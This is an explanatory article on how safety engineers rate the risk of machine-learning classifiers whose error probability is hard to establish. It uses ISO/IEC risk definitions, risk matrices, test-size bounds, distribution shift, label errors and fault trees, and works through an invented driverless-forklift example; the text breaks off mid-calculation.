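# Rating the Risk of Machine-Learning Classifiers Whose Error Probability Is Hard to Determine

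## How is a safety risk normally rated, and where does a classifier fit in?

A machine-learning classifier is a program that sorts inputs into classes, such as camera images into "person" and "no person", using a rule that a training procedure has fitted to labelled examples. Manufacturers use classifiers in vehicles, medical devices and industrial machines, where a wrong answer can contribute to an injury. Safety engineers decide how much protection a machine needs by rating its risks, normally by how severe a harm would be and how probable it is. Severity is usually no harder to judge for a classifier than for any other component, but probability is difficult to judge because it depends on how often the classifier errs in real use. Engineers often lack that number or have one they cannot trust.

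### The vocabulary of risk

The basic terms come from *Safety aspects* (2014), better known as Guide 51, which the international standards bodies ISO and IEC wrote for people who draft safety standards. It defines harm as injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment. A hazard is a potential source of harm, and a hazardous situation is a circumstance that exposes people, property or the environment to a hazard. For example, a forklift moving towards a person it has not recognised is a hazard, the person standing within its reach is the hazardous situation, and a broken leg is the harm.

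The same guide defines risk as the "combination of the probability of occurrence of harm and the severity of that ...". The probability depends on how much people are exposed to the hazard, whether a hazardous event happens, and whether anyone can still avoid or limit the harm. Safety is freedom from risk that is not tolerable, and what counts as tolerable depends on what a society currently accepts in a given context. Some risk always remains, so ISO/IEC advise against using "safe" as a label. They prefer "protective helmet" to "safety helmet", because buyers may read "safety" as a guarantee.

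General standards on artificial intelligence define risk as the effect of uncertainty on an organisation's objectives. The final draft of ISO's *Medical devices* (2026), guidance on machine learning in medical devices, notes that this differs from its own definition, which is based on probability and severity. ISO published the finished guidance in June 2026.

Engineers rate risks early in their work. In the sequence that the National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) lays out, they identify the hazards, evaluate their likelihood and consequences, and then use the result to decide which safeguards to build first, so an error in the rating carries over into the design.

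### From "combination" to a matrix

The word "combination" does not specify how to calculate risk from probability and severity. The first edition of ISO/IEC Guide 51 joined the two with "and", which was no more specific. Haimerl and Reich (2025) note in *Risk-based evaluation of machine learning-based classification methods used for medical devices* that the medical-device standards do not specify the combination either, and that multiplication is one standard approach.

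Multiplying severity by probability is useful because it gives the average harm per use. An accident that causes 1,000 units of harm and happens once in 10,000 uses causes an average of 0.1 units per use over the long run. An accident that causes 10 units and happens once in 100 uses has the same average, so the two count as equal risks. An engineer can add these averages across different accidents to get a total for a whole machine. However, multiplying requires severity to be a number, and Haimerl and Reich note that people usually rate it in words. Anyone who multiplies has therefore decided, at least implicitly, how many bruises are as bad as one death.

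A risk matrix avoids most of this arithmetic by replacing both quantities with levels. The levels below follow an example that Haimerl and Reich take from the ISO guidance for medical devices (they print the lowest probability band as "under 10⁻³", evidently a mistake for 10⁻⁶). The cell entries had to be invented because ISO's *Medical devices* (2019), the risk-management standard numbered ISO 14971, requires manufacturers to set criteria for acceptable risk but does not specify the acceptable levels.

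| Probability of the harm | Negligible | Minor | Serious | Critical | Catastrophic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent (10⁻³ or more) | investigate | reduce | reduce | reduce | reduce |
| Probable (10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³) | accept | investigate | reduce | reduce | reduce |
| Occasional (10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴) | accept | accept | investigate | reduce | reduce |
| Remote (10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵) | accept | accept | accept | investigate | reduce |
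| Improbable (under 10⁻⁶) | accept | accept | accept | accept | investigate |

The engineer reads the risk rating where the row for the probability crosses the column for the severity. "Reduce" means the manufacturer must lower the risk before selling the product, "investigate" means the risk needs a closer look, and "accept" means no further reduction is necessary.

Probability falls by a factor of ten from each band to the next one down. If each severity level is also ten times as bad as the one to its left, as Haimerl and Reich assume, then the "investigate" cells running from top left to bottom right mark a roughly constant level of risk. Using the matrix then amounts to multiplying probability by severity, rounded to the nearest power of ten.

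People often number the levels of probability and severity and multiply the ranks, but this is not equivalent to multiplying the underlying quantities. On scales that rise by factors of ten, multiplying a probability p by a severity c corresponds to *adding* their ranks, since log(p × c) = log p + log c. If both scales run from 1 to 5, a frequent but negligible harm has ranks 5 and 1, and an occasional, serious one has ranks 3 and 3. Both pairs add up to 6, so the two harms should get the same rating, but multiplying the ranks gives 5 and 9. Multiplying ranks is still fairly common. *A new integrated hybrid technique for risk assessment in human-robot collaboration* scores hazards by multiplying a severity rank by an occurrence rank between 1 and 10, and relies on expert judgement for the occurrence rank because robust historical data are not available. Such scores may put the hazards of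 one laboratory into a sensible order, but a score of 40 does not necessarily mean twice the risk of a score of 20.

Any matrix has two further weaknesses. First, the bands are wide, so probabilities of 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ and 9.9 × 10⁻⁶ share a row although one is nine times the other, while a step from 9.9 × 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ changes the rating. Second, the names of the bands have no fixed numerical meaning, so a rating that reports only the name is close to useless without its scale. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf, 2023) gives an example in which "occasional" covers 10⁻³ to 10⁻¹. The lower limit of that band is ten times the upper limit of "occasional" in the table above.

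### Two steps from failure to injury

ISO 14971 divides the probability half of risk once more. Outsourced Pharma (2021), a trade publication, describes the figure in the standard's annex on basic concepts: P₁ is the probability that a hazardous situation occurs, P₂ is the probability that the hazardous situation leads to harm, and the probability of harm is

P = P₁ × P₂.

The column presents this as a way to correct the common but mistaken belief that a hazardous situation always ends in harm. A test that misses a tumour puts a patient in a hazardous situation, but another doctor may still find the tumour in time. P₁ is the probability that the test misses the tumour, and P₂ is the probability that the miss then leads to harm.

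Multiplying by P₂ follows from the rules of probability, because P₂ is the conditional probability of harm *given* the hazardous situation. Unlike multiplying probability by severity, it doesn't require putting different injuries on a common numerical scale. The result is only one of the two components of risk; the other is severity, which is kept separate as the column of the matrix.

### What a classifier gets wrong

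A classifier cannot injure anyone directly, because it only produces a label that something else acts on. The Johner Institute, a consultancy, says the same of incorrect information in general in *hazard and hazardous situation*, its explanation of the ISO 14971 terms, but adds that such information can be one of the chain of causes that leads to a hazard. Haimerl and Reich place a wrong classification one step later in the chain and call it a hazardous situation in itself. That seems reasonable for a diagnostic test with no second safeguard. For a machine that has one, the Johner Institute's placement fits better, since a person the camera misses is in little danger if another device stops the vehicle.

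With only two classes, a classifier's answer can turn out in four ways:

| | Classifier reports a person | Classifier reports no person |
|---|---|---|
| A person is there | correct detection (true positive) | miss (false negative) |
| No person is there | false alarm (false positive) | correct all-clear (true negative) |

The miss rate is the number of misses divided by the number of inputs that really contain a person. The false-alarm rate is the number of false alarms divided by the number of inputs that contain nobody. Because the denominators differ, one rate can be tiny while the other is large. The misclassification probability, the chance that an input drawn at random from real use receives the wrong class, mixes the two. If a share *q* of all inputs contains a person, then

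misclassification probability = *q* × miss rate + (1 − *q*) × false-alarm rate.

An overall error rate that combines misses and false alarms can mislead badly, because the risk of hitting somebody depends mainly on the miss rate. In an aisle that is empty 99% of the time, a program that always answered "no person" would be wrong on only 1% of its inputs, but it would miss every person.

A miss rate also depends on the classifier's settings. Many classifiers compute a score and report a person only when the score passes a threshold. Haimerl and Reich model the rates of misses and false alarms as functions of that threshold. Misses fall to zero at one end of the threshold's range and false alarms at the other, and in between, reducing one increases the other. Miss rates measured at different thresholds are therefore not comparable, even for the same classifier.

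### Random and systematic failure

Engineers can usually take the probability of a hardware failure from records. Electromechanical parts fail through physical causes such as radiation, and although nobody can predict which unit will fail next, engineers can calculate a failure rate from many units. Khlaaf names the usual measures, mean time between failures and mean time to failure, and contrasts them with what is available for software, which does not wear out. Her example of a software failure is a race condition, in which two parts of a program wrongly access the same variable at the same moment. Such a failure is systematic, meaning that it recurs whenever the same conditions recur. Replacing the program with a fresh copy does not help, because only a change to the design, the documentation or something similar removes the cause.

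A classifier's errors are systematic in this sense. If a frozen classifier mislabels an image, it will normally give the same wrong label when shown that image again, and a new camera of the same make will not help. The errors come from what the program learned, for example from training data with gaps. The National Academies conclude that perception systems built with machine learning will never be perfect, and that designers must plan for this.

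Khlaaf argues that because software failures are systematic, measuring software safety through random failures is technically infeasible. She also considers it unhelpful, because it does not uncover the design problems that cause the failures, and she thinks the limitations are even worse for machine-learning models. A classifier still has an error rate, however. The program may respond the same way to the same input every time, but it encounters people in different clothes, postures and light. Its probability of error is the share of those encounters in which it errs.

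Part of the objection still holds, because the probability describes the classifier and its surroundings together. The same program may have a different error rate in another building, even if its code is unchanged. An average also hides which people bear the risk. If the classifier misses a worker in a dark coat at nine o'clock, it will probably miss the same worker at ten, and reliably detecting the other 499 workers does not reduce that person's risk.

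The standards treat random and systematic failures separately. ISO's *Medical devices* (2020), the guidance that accompanies ISO 14971, has one clause on hazardous situations caused by random faults, another on those caused by systematic faults, and a third on risks whose probability nobody can estimate. For software, some standards use the rigour of development instead of a failure rate.

### A forklift as an example

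In this made-up example, with invented numbers, a driverless forklift shares a warehouse with people on foot. A camera feeds a classifier, and the vehicle brakes when the classifier reports a person. In a test of 2,000 encounters with a person in the vehicle's path, the classifier missed the person in 4, a miss rate of 0.2%. A separate laser scanner should stop the vehicle whatever the classifier reports, but it fails in 1 of 100 encounters. When both fail, the forklift touches the person, and one contact in ten causes a serious injury.

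The two steps of ISO 14971 fit if the first step ends at the contact:

- P₁, the probability of a contact, is 0.002 × 0.01 = 2 × 10⁻⁵ per encounter.
- P₂, the probability that a contact causes a serious injury, is 0.1.
- P, the probability of a serious injury, is 2 × 10⁻⁵ × 0.1 = 2 × 10⁻⁶ per encounter.

Two in a million falls in the band from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵, so the probability is "remote". In the matrix above, the entry for a remote chance of a serious injury is "accept", and the manufacturer could stop there. But the next band begins at 10⁻⁵, only five times higher. If the classifier had missed 20 people in the test instead of 4, the miss rate would be 1% and the product would reach 10⁻⁵. The probability for the same forklift would then be "occasional", and the matrix entry would be "investigate".

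The forklift's probability of causing serious injury is given per encounter, so its yearly risk also depends on how many encounters it has. A forklift that meets people 100 times a day on 250 days a year has 25,000 encounters annually, which makes 0.05 serious injuries a year, or about one in twenty years. A company with twenty such forklifts should expect about one a year. Guide 51 includes exposure in probability, and a per-encounter figure leaves it out. That figure is still convenient for studying the classifier, and the forklift's bands all refer to it, but a warehouse manager would want the yearly figure as well.

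The rating "remote" depends on three assumptions. The first is that the miss rate is known, although it was estimated from only four misses. The second is that the rate measured in the test also holds in this warehouse, which has its own lighting, work clothes and stacked goods. The third, needed to multiply 0.002 by 0.01, is that the classifier and the scanner fail independently, meaning that the scanner is no more likely to fail when the camera has missed somebody than when it hasn't.

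## Why is a classifier's error probability hard to determine?

The forklift's rating was based on a 0.2% chance that its classifier misses a person. A frozen classifier always gives the same answer for the same image, so that chance depends on which images it receives, and therefore on where the forklift works.

### The chance lies in the inputs

Two NASA researchers described ordinary software in the same way in 1993. A program is either right or wrong on each input, wrote Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, and chance enters through the surroundings that supply the inputs. For a classifier this gives

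misclassification probability = sum over all inputs *x* of P(*x*) × e(*x*),

where P(*x*) is how often the input *x* occurs in use, and e(*x*) is 1 if the classifier gets *x* wrong and 0 if it gets *x* right. Training fixes e. The place of use fixes P, the distribution of inputs that engineers call the operational profile. An error probability therefore belongs to a classifier and an operational profile together, and a figure quoted for the classifier alone is incomplete.

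Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, wrote that the reliability of software in general depends on the environment in which it is used. The same operating system can be far more reliable at one site than at another. They added that nobody could predict a program's reliability in one environment from tests in another, because nobody knew how to measure how demanding an environment is. The National Academies, in a chapter on defence software, likewise expect one piece of software to have different reliability values under different patterns of use.

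The forklift's test results show how much this can matter once the encounters are split by time of day:

| | Encounters | Misses | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day | 1,900 | 2 | 0.105% |
| Night | 100 | 2 | 2% |
| All | 2,000 | 4 | 0.2% |

Only 5% of the test encounters took place at night. Suppose the manufacturer sells the forklift to a warehouse where the night share is 40%, and the two miss rates stay as they were. The expected miss rate there is

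0.4 × 0.02 + 0.6 × 0.00105 = 0.0086,

or about 0.86%, more than four times the test figure. With the laser scanner and the one-in-ten chance of serious injury from a contact, the probability of a serious injury rises from 2 × 10⁻⁶ to 8.6 × 10⁻⁶ per encounter. The rating is still "remote", but only just. At a site with 48% night work it would become "occasional", and the entry in the matrix would change from "accept" to "investigate", although the forklift is the same.

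The night rate is uncertain because it is based on only two misses. If the true rate is 2%, a test of 100 night encounters will, by chance, produce no misses about 13% of the time and four or more about 14% of the time. The engineer would have predicted a miss rate of 0.06% for the new warehouse after no night misses and 1.7% after four.

Safety engineers also often want failures per hour, which depend on the environment in a second way, through how often the classifier is used. *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021), a white paper by a largely French working group from the aircraft, railway and car industries, gives an example. A classifier that errs on one obstacle in 1,000 fails 0.06 times an hour in a city if it meets an obstacle every minute, but 0.001 times an hour in the countryside if it meets one every hour.

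### How many encounters a test needs

Suppose a test of *n* independent encounters produces no misses. If the true miss probability is *p*, the chance of this result is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−*np*) when *p* is small. This chance falls to 5% when *np* = ln 20, or about 3. If *p* were larger than 3/*n*, a test with no misses would happen less than 5% of the time, so statisticians call 3/*n* the 95% upper confidence bound on *p*.

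Bounding the error probability at 1% takes 300 error-free encounters, and bounding it at 10⁻⁵ takes 300,000. The second figure also appears in a table from the industrial safety standard IEC 61508, which *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* (Daniels and Tudor, 2022) reproduces. According to the table, a program needs 3 × 10⁵ demands without failure to support a failure probability of 10⁻⁵ per demand at 95% confidence, or 4.6 × 10⁵ at 99%.

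Which of these bounds the forklift needs depends on the rest of the machine. With an independent scanner that fails once in 100 encounters, a miss rate below 1% keeps the injury probability under 10⁻⁵. The test is large enough to show this for the mix of day and night it covered, since 4 misses in 2,000 encounters give an upper bound of about 0.46%. Without the scanner, the miss rate would have to stay below 10⁻⁵ to bring the injury probability under 10⁻⁶, the "improbable" row. Showing that would take 300,000 encounters without a miss, or about 474,000 with one miss. One forklift with 25,000 encounters a year would need twelve years to collect 300,000.

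The argument that testing cannot establish very low failure rates comes from aviation, where the targets are much stricter. Butler and Finelli considered a required failure probability of 10⁻⁹ for a ten-hour flight, which corresponds to a mean time to failure of about 10¹⁰ hours. A single test copy would run for more than a million years on average before failing. With ten thousand copies running in parallel, the first failure would still take an average of 114 years, and Butler and Finelli thought that projects could rarely afford more than ten copies.

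Littlewood and Strigini found the same gap between required and demonstrable reliability by calculating what a failure-free record implies about future failures. If a program has run for *t*₀ hours without failure, and the observer knows nothing else about it, the probability that it runs for another *t* hours without failure is *t*₀/(*t*₀ + *t*). After 1,000 failure-free hours, there is an even chance of another 1,000. An even chance of a billion more would require a billion failure-free hours first. The aviation requirement of 10⁻⁹ failures per hour is not excessive, however. They point out that it still leaves roughly a 10% chance of one such failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years.

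Later writers often credited this work with proving a fixed limit of 10⁻⁴ or 10⁻⁵. In their twenty-year retrospective, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) said they had never claimed one. The limit depends on the system, what evidence people can collect about it, and how much testing they can afford.

A classifier is easier to test than a flight-control program in one respect, because its inputs can be tested much faster than they arrive in use. Butler and Finelli conceded that their argument might not apply to a system with rare inputs and very quick tests. At one input a day and a tenth of a second per test, the million years of testing fall to about 1.3 years. They set this case aside because real-time systems do not work this way, but a camera that captures 100 people a day comes closer to it. At a tenth of a second each, a computer can process 300,000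 recorded images in a little over eight hours.

Someone still has to record the images and decide the right answer for each one. Littlewood and Strigini saw the same problem in software testing generally. Faster computers made very long simulated tests practical, and the uncertainty shifted to the test equipment and to whatever decides whether an output is correct.

### Images that repeat one another

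In the 3/*n* rule, *n* is the number of independent trials, which is easy to overcount in video. Suppose the forklift's camera takes ten images a second and an encounter lasts five seconds, so 2,000 encounters supply 100,000 images. If the classifier made no errors on them, counting images would give a bound of 0.003%, while counting encounters would give 0.15%, which is fifty times higher.

The second engineer is usually closer to the truth. Successive images show the same person in the same coat under the same lamp, so a classifier that misses the first will probably miss the next. Survey statisticians have a standard correction for clustered data. With *m* images per encounter and a correlation ρ between errors in the same encounter, the images are worth roughly

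(number of images) / (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With no correlation the test keeps its 100,000 trials and with perfect correlation it has 2,000. A correlation of 0.5, halfway between, leaves only about 3,900, so even moderate similarity destroys most of the apparent gain. There is also a catch for anyone who wants to use the formula after a clean test: estimating ρ takes errors, and a clean test contains none. Counting encounters is the safer habit.

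Encounters can also be near-duplicates of one another. If the 2,000 encounters involve only 40 workers, each worker appears an average of 50 times. The two night misses may both have been the same worker in the same dark jacket, in which case the night rate is based on one event.

### When the site differs from the test

Moving the forklift to a site with more night work causes distribution shift, a difference between the inputs in training or testing and those in real use. This shift is mild because the engineer knew the two miss rates and only had to weight them differently.

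The National Academies distinguish three causes of shift. A deployed system may enter conditions that the training data covered poorly. The training data may come from a simulation that differs from reality, which developers often accept because dangerous situations are rare and hard to record. Or the mix of cases may change, which matters because training for a low overall error rate tends to worsen performance on rare cases. Their example is a medical imaging system trained on data from patients at a university hospital and then used at a hospital that treats mostly veterans or people from rural areas.

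Reweighting corrects only for a change in the mix of cases, and only if somebody has measured the error rate for each kind of case. Suppose 5% of all encounters at the new warehouse happen in a cold store, where people wear hooded jackets, and the test included no such encounters. The miss rate in the cold store could be anything from 0 to 100%. If the other 95% of encounters keep their expected miss rate of 0.86%, the rate for the whole site lies between 0.8% and 5.8%, and more testing at the old site will not narrow that range.

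An engineer may not even know which kinds of case to separate. The National Academies mention a system for telling bears from dogs that turned out to rely heavily on snow in the background. The forklift's classifier might have learned to recognise reflective vests, which everyone wore on the day of the test. The test records would then show no problem, and nobody would think to sort the encounters by clothing. In places that change, new objects will also inevitably appear, even within the conditions a system was designed for.

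### Wrong and disputed labels

A tester counts a classifier's errors by comparing its answers with labels, which people usually supply. Recent work on public datasets suggests that people make labeling mistakes often enough to matter. *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (2026) looks for objects with no box drawn around them, boxes in the wrong place and boxes with the wrong class in datasets including KITTI, a widely used collection of street scenes filmed from a car. Most of the label errors it found in KITTI concern small objects. *Learning to Detect Label Errors by Making Them* (2025) trains a program to spot labels that were damaged on purpose, then runs it on the original data. It prints 90 pairs of images with real label errors from five well-known datasets. These show that all five datasets contain errors, but they are not a random sample and give no error rate.

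Even a few labelling errors could substantially distort the forklift classifier's measured error rate. If the labellers and the classifier both missed a person in 4 test encounters, those encounters would count as correct all-clears, and the true number of misses would be 8 instead of the recorded 4. This is plausible because a small figure in a dark corner is hard for both to detect. A bound of 10⁻⁵ would require labels that are wrong in far fewer than one in 100,000 encounters, at least for the people the classifier misses.

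Rechecking the labels does not fully solve the problem, because some images have no agreed label. The number of label errors found in KITTI depends on the checking procedure's confidence threshold, since a lower threshold includes more ambiguous cases. Delseny and colleagues show that ambiguity can start with the definition of a class. A dictionary defines a pedestrian as a person going on foot, which leaves out people in wheelchairs. Replacing "pedestrian" with "person" includes them, but the term is still vague. The forklift's manufacturer has to decide whether a sleeve visible behind a shelf counts as a person, and the measured miss rate will depend on that decision.

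### Inputs that somebody has altered

The sum at the start of this section weights each input by how often it occurs. This weighting stops making sense when an attacker chooses inputs to cause errors, because the attacker can present an image that would almost never arise by accident whenever they want. Researchers have fooled vision systems with small changes to an image and with stickers on real objects.

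RobustBench, a public benchmark, measures how many images a classifier still gets right when an attacker may alter them within set limits. The National Academies reported in 2025 that the field had not got much beyond 70% on it. The remaining 30% describes what a determined attacker could achieve, not the error probability of a machine in use. In a warehouse, the rate of such errors depends on how many attackers there are and what they can reach, and safety engineers have no failure records from which to estimate it. The risk may well be small for a forklift behind a locked gate, but a test with ordinary images provides no evidence of whether it is.

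### Retraining makes the evidence old

After the test, the forklift's manufacturer will want to correct the two night misses. The obvious way is to add similar images to the training data and train again. This changes the program and may also change its answers to daytime images.

Daniels and Tudor state that, for ordinary software, a claim from statistical testing holds only for the version tested, on the same hardware and with the same operational profile. After a change, testing must start again from zero unless someone can justify keeping the old results. Littlewood and Strigini explain that this is hard to justify because an attempted repair can introduce a new fault, and nothing limits how much worse the new fault is. The only way they saw to gain confidence in a repair was to run the program for a long time afterwards without a failure.

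The National Academies conclude that systems in changing surroundings need a continuous loop of new data, retraining and fresh verification, so freezing the classifier permanently is unattractive. But retraining limits how much evidence can be collected about each version. A company with twenty forklifts collects 300,000 encounters with people in about seven months. If it retrains the classifier every three months, each version has at most 125,000 encounters before it is replaced. Even if a version makes no errors, that data supports only an upper bound of 2.4 × 10⁻⁵ on its error probability.

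Stored recordings partly relieve the problem, because the manufacturer can run every new version on the same recorded encounters within hours, which is impossible for a mechanical part. But the recordings must stay out of the training data, and they become less useful as the warehouse changes. Repeated use also makes them less useful, because a team that keeps choosing the version with the best score on one set of recordings will gradually fit its product to that set.

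### From a dataset to real use

Many of these difficulties appear in the 2021 white paper by Delseny and colleagues, which lists seven main challenges for certifying machine learning: probabilistic assessment, resilience, specifiability, data quality and representativeness, explainability, robustness, and verifiability. They call the chapter on probabilistic assessment a first conclusion of work in progress that may contain inaccuracies.

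The authors attribute part of the difficulty to safety engineers and machine-learning developers using the word "risk" differently. To a safety engineer, risk combines the probability of an event with its severity. In machine learning, it is the average penalty a model would incur over all the inputs it might meet. Nobody can compute this average, because nobody knows the full distribution of inputs. Developers instead compute the "empirical risk", the average penalty over the examples they have. It approximates the true average well if the examples are independent draws from the distribution met in use, but repeated frames and distribution shift violate this condition. The authors expect classifiers to perform worse in operation than on the dataset, probably by a wide margin.

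They found no practical way to close the gap. A classical theorem does relate the two averages, but in their example it calls for around 10¹⁵ training examples to bring the margin down to 10⁻⁵. They leave the following questions open:

- How can engineers identify all the relevant events, and estimate the probability and harm of each?
- How can a definition of risk express familiar safety requirements such as a safety margin?
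- What penalties should training use so that they reflect safety?
- How can engineers translate performance on a dataset into performance in operation?
- Are there workable methods for comparing the error in operation with the error on the dataset?

The forklift's manufacturer faces the fourth question when it sells to a new warehouse. The paper also gives a rule of thumb for how much the answer matters. If the model's uncertainty is far above the acceptable risk for the system, careful engineering of the model will not help, and the system needs an independent safeguard. If the two are similar, engineers have to control the model's errors and ordinary engineering faults together. If the model's uncertainty is far lower, the existing standards are enough. The forklift's miss rate of 0.2% puts it in the first situation, which is why it has a scanner.

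The paper argues, less convincingly, that machine-learning models are "stochastic by nature" and therefore suffer from random errors, as hardware does, in addition to systematic ones. But it deals only with models whose training ends before use. Training such a model on a different sample of data would produce different errors, so chance affects which errors it has. Once training is over, those errors are fixed, and the remaining chance comes from the inputs, as it does for Butler and Finelli's programs.

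### Is the problem peculiar to machine learning?

Much of this applies to ordinary software, which usually has no failure rate either. DO-178C, the main standard for aircraft software, states that developing software to one of its levels "does not imply the assignment of a failure rate". Engineers still disagree about whether such a rate makes sense. Littlewood and Strigini hold that probability is the natural way to express uncertainty about design faults, but they acknowledge that some practitioners they respect think putting numbers on design faults invites self-deception.

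Daniels and Tudor are among the sceptics. Both work for software-safety firms, one of which sells a tool for mathematically proving programs, the approach their paper favours. They object to the assumption that a program has the same probability of success each time it runs. Many programs store information between runs, so a counter may overflow on run 65,536 after 65,535 flawless ones. A program's surroundings also change. A program that mishandles 29 February could run without failure for 35,040 hours from 1 March 2016 and then fail on 29 February 2020.

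The first half of this objection does not apply to a classifier that judges one image at a time, since it stores nothing between images. Daniels and Tudor allow that the assumption may hold for a simple program without memory. The leap-day example still applies, because a warehouse can also have conditions that occur on one day in four years. But in ordinary conditions a classifier is easier to measure than most safety software. It performs one narrow task thousands of times, its answers are right or wrong (disputed labels aside), and it errs often enough for a test of moderate size to find errors. It took 2,000 encounters to find that a classifier misses about one person in 500, whereas it would be hard to find that a flight-control program fails once in 10⁹ hours.

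A classifier lacks the other evidence that engineers use when they have no failure rate. They can check an ordinary program against a written specification and pick test cases that each represent a group of inputs. Delseny and colleagues note that it is not yet clear how to define such groups for neural networks, the type of model behind most image classifiers. A newly trained classifier also has no service record comparable to that of aircraft software. Daniels and Tudor report that no airliner has been lost in passenger service because software built to the standard failed to implement its requirements, though this excludes accidents in which the requirements themselves were wrong, such as the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes.

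The maker of a small conventional program can also argue that it may contain no faults. Littlewood and Strigini wrote in 2011 that good development practice is evidence for this, rather than for any particular failure rate. A program with a fair chance of being fault-free can be acceptable even if nobody can say how often it would fail if it did have faults. The forklift's manufacturer cannot argue this way, because its classifier has already missed four people.

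## How does a misclassification lead to other hazards?

In the test, the classifier missed a person four times, but the laser scanner stopped the forklift each time, so the misses hurt nobody. To rate the risk, an engineer therefore has to trace how an error affects the rest of the machine as well as count how often it occurs.

### From a wrong label to an injury

In the forklift, the path from a miss to an injury has five steps:

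1. The classifier reports "no person" for an image that shows a worker.
2. The vehicle's internal map of its surroundings therefore shows an empty aisle.
3. The control program keeps the speed at 2 metres per second instead of braking.
4. The forklift approaches the worker, who is now in a hazardous situation.
5. The forklift hits the worker and breaks a leg.

The sequence can stop at any step. If the classifier recognises the worker in the next image, a tenth of a second later, the only effect is that the forklift travels another 20 centimetres before it brakes. The worker may step out of the aisle, the scanner may stop the vehicle, or the contact may be light.

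One error can also start several sequences of events at once, because several functions may use the same map. Suppose the warehouse's forklifts share their maps, and the lighting system uses them to switch off the lamps in empty aisles. If the classifier misses a worker in an aisle, a second forklift may choose a route through it, and the lamps may go out, making the worker harder to recognise in the next image.

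False alarms lead to different harms. If the classifier mistakes a coat on a hook for a person, the forklift brakes hard, and a vehicle behind may run into it. Each of these sequences has its own probability and severity, so each needs its own entry in the risk matrix.

### Correct outputs can be hazardous too

An output can be correct and still create a hazard. Smith, Denney and Pai (2020), in *Hazard Contribution Modes of Machine Learning Components*, sort the outputs of a learned component in two ways. An output is accurate if it lies within set bounds of a reference value, such as the true label, and otherwise it is in error. It is expected if the component performs at least as well as it did in validation, on inputs that the requirements cover. Unexpected outputs are those that nobody anticipated or observed during validation. All four combinations can put a system into a hazardous state,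 and the paper calls them hazard contribution modes. It gives an example of each:

| | Accurate | In error |
|---|---|---|
| Expected | A lane-keeping system correctly measures its distance from lane markings that are no longer valid | Sensor errors make the lane seem farther away than it is, and the car's correction takes it out of its lane |
| Unexpected | An unmanned aircraft banks left, as its training rewarded, when the rules of the air require both aircraft to bank right | A car fails to detect a pedestrian in dark clothes against a dark background |

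In the lane-marking example, road workers have removed the old markings, but the system can still detect them. The developers did not consider this case when they collected the training data. The system measures the distance to the old line correctly and may steer the car into the neighbouring lane.

Whether this output is wrong depends on the labels. If the labellers marked every visible line, a tester would count the output as correct even though the line no longer marks a lane. Smith and colleagues allow the reference value to differ from what the system requires. The problem is similar to the earlier question of whether a person in a wheelchair counts as a pedestrian.

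The line between expected and unexpected outputs is harder to draw, since one might call a marking absent from the training data unexpected. Smith and colleagues acknowledge that the two kinds have similar effects and share many causes, but they keep the distinction because it affects the choice of countermeasures. Developers can largely prevent expected hazards with better data and training objectives, whereas unexpected ones need monitoring during operation and safeguards elsewhere in the system.

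A risk rating based only on an error rate leaves out the hazards from correct outputs. Suppose that when the forklift brakes hard for a person, its load slides off and seriously injures that person once in 200,000 stops. The classifier correctly detects the person in 99.8% of encounters, so correct detections lead to about 5 × 10⁻⁶ serious injuries per encounter, compared with 2 × 10⁻⁶ from misses. A perfect classifier would remove the risk from misses but leave the larger risk from hard braking, which the manufacturer could reduce only by securing the load or making the forklift brake more gently.

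### Finding the sequences in advance

Engineers can search for such sequences before an accident happens. One established method is the hazard and operability study, or HAZOP, which comes from the chemical industry. A team of specialists goes through a diagram of the system and, for each part or connection, combines an attribute, such as "data value", with a guide word, such as "no", "too late" or "wrong". Each combination describes a deviation from the design, and the team records its possible causes, consequences and countermeasures.

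*Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (Dong, Huang and colleagues, 2021) applies HAZOP to a simulated underwater vehicle that inspects equipment such as pipelines and power cables. One row of its HAZOP table lists misclassification as the cause of a "wrong value" deviation in the data passed from object detection to obstacle avoidance and path planning. The listed consequences are erratic navigation, an unsafe distance from the equipment, a collision with it, and a failed inspection. A failed inspection may only cost money, while a collision with a pipeline could pollute the sea, so the severity of a misclassification depends on which consequence follows.

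The same row lists three countermeasures. The vehicle can also use acoustic guidance, or it can keep the maximum safe distance when the classification is uncertain. The third option is for developers to require a minimum reliability from the classifier for critical objects, and only this one requires knowing an error probability.

One deviation in a HAZOP table can have several causes and several consequences, so the table does not show how events combine. Dong and colleagues write out each scenario as a chain of events. In one chain, a piece of equipment is misclassified, and three intermediate events follow before the vehicle loses its safe distance. They then join the chains that end in the same event into a fault tree, a diagram used to calculate the probability of a hazard from the probabilities of basic events.

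The joints in the tree are called gates. The event above an AND gate happens only if all the events below it happen, and if those are independent, the engineer multiplies their probabilities. The event above an OR gate happens if any event below it happens, and if the probabilities of those events are small, adding them gives a close approximation.

The forklift needs only a small tree. Suppose that, besides the failures already considered, a brake failure causes a contact in 2 of every million encounters:

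- A serious injury requires a contact AND a contact that injures seriously (0.1).
- A contact requires a brake failure (2 × 10⁻⁶) OR a failure of both detection devices.
- A failure of both devices requires a miss by the classifier (0.002) AND a failure of the scanner (0.01).

Working from the bottom up, we add the brakes' contribution to the earlier figure of 2 × 10⁻⁵ for both devices. This gives 2.2 × 10⁻⁵ for a contact, and therefore 2.2 × 10⁻⁶ for a serious injury.

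### Passing a target down to the classifier

The same tree also works from the top down. Suppose the manufacturer wants to keep serious injuries below 10⁻⁶ per encounter, which is the "improbable" row of the matrix. Contacts must then stay below 10⁻⁵. The brakes account for 2 × 10⁻⁶ of this, which leaves 8 × 10⁻⁶ for a joint failure of the two devices. With a scanner that fails once in 100 encounters, the classifier may miss at most

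8 × 10⁻⁶ / 0.01 = 8 × 10⁻⁴,

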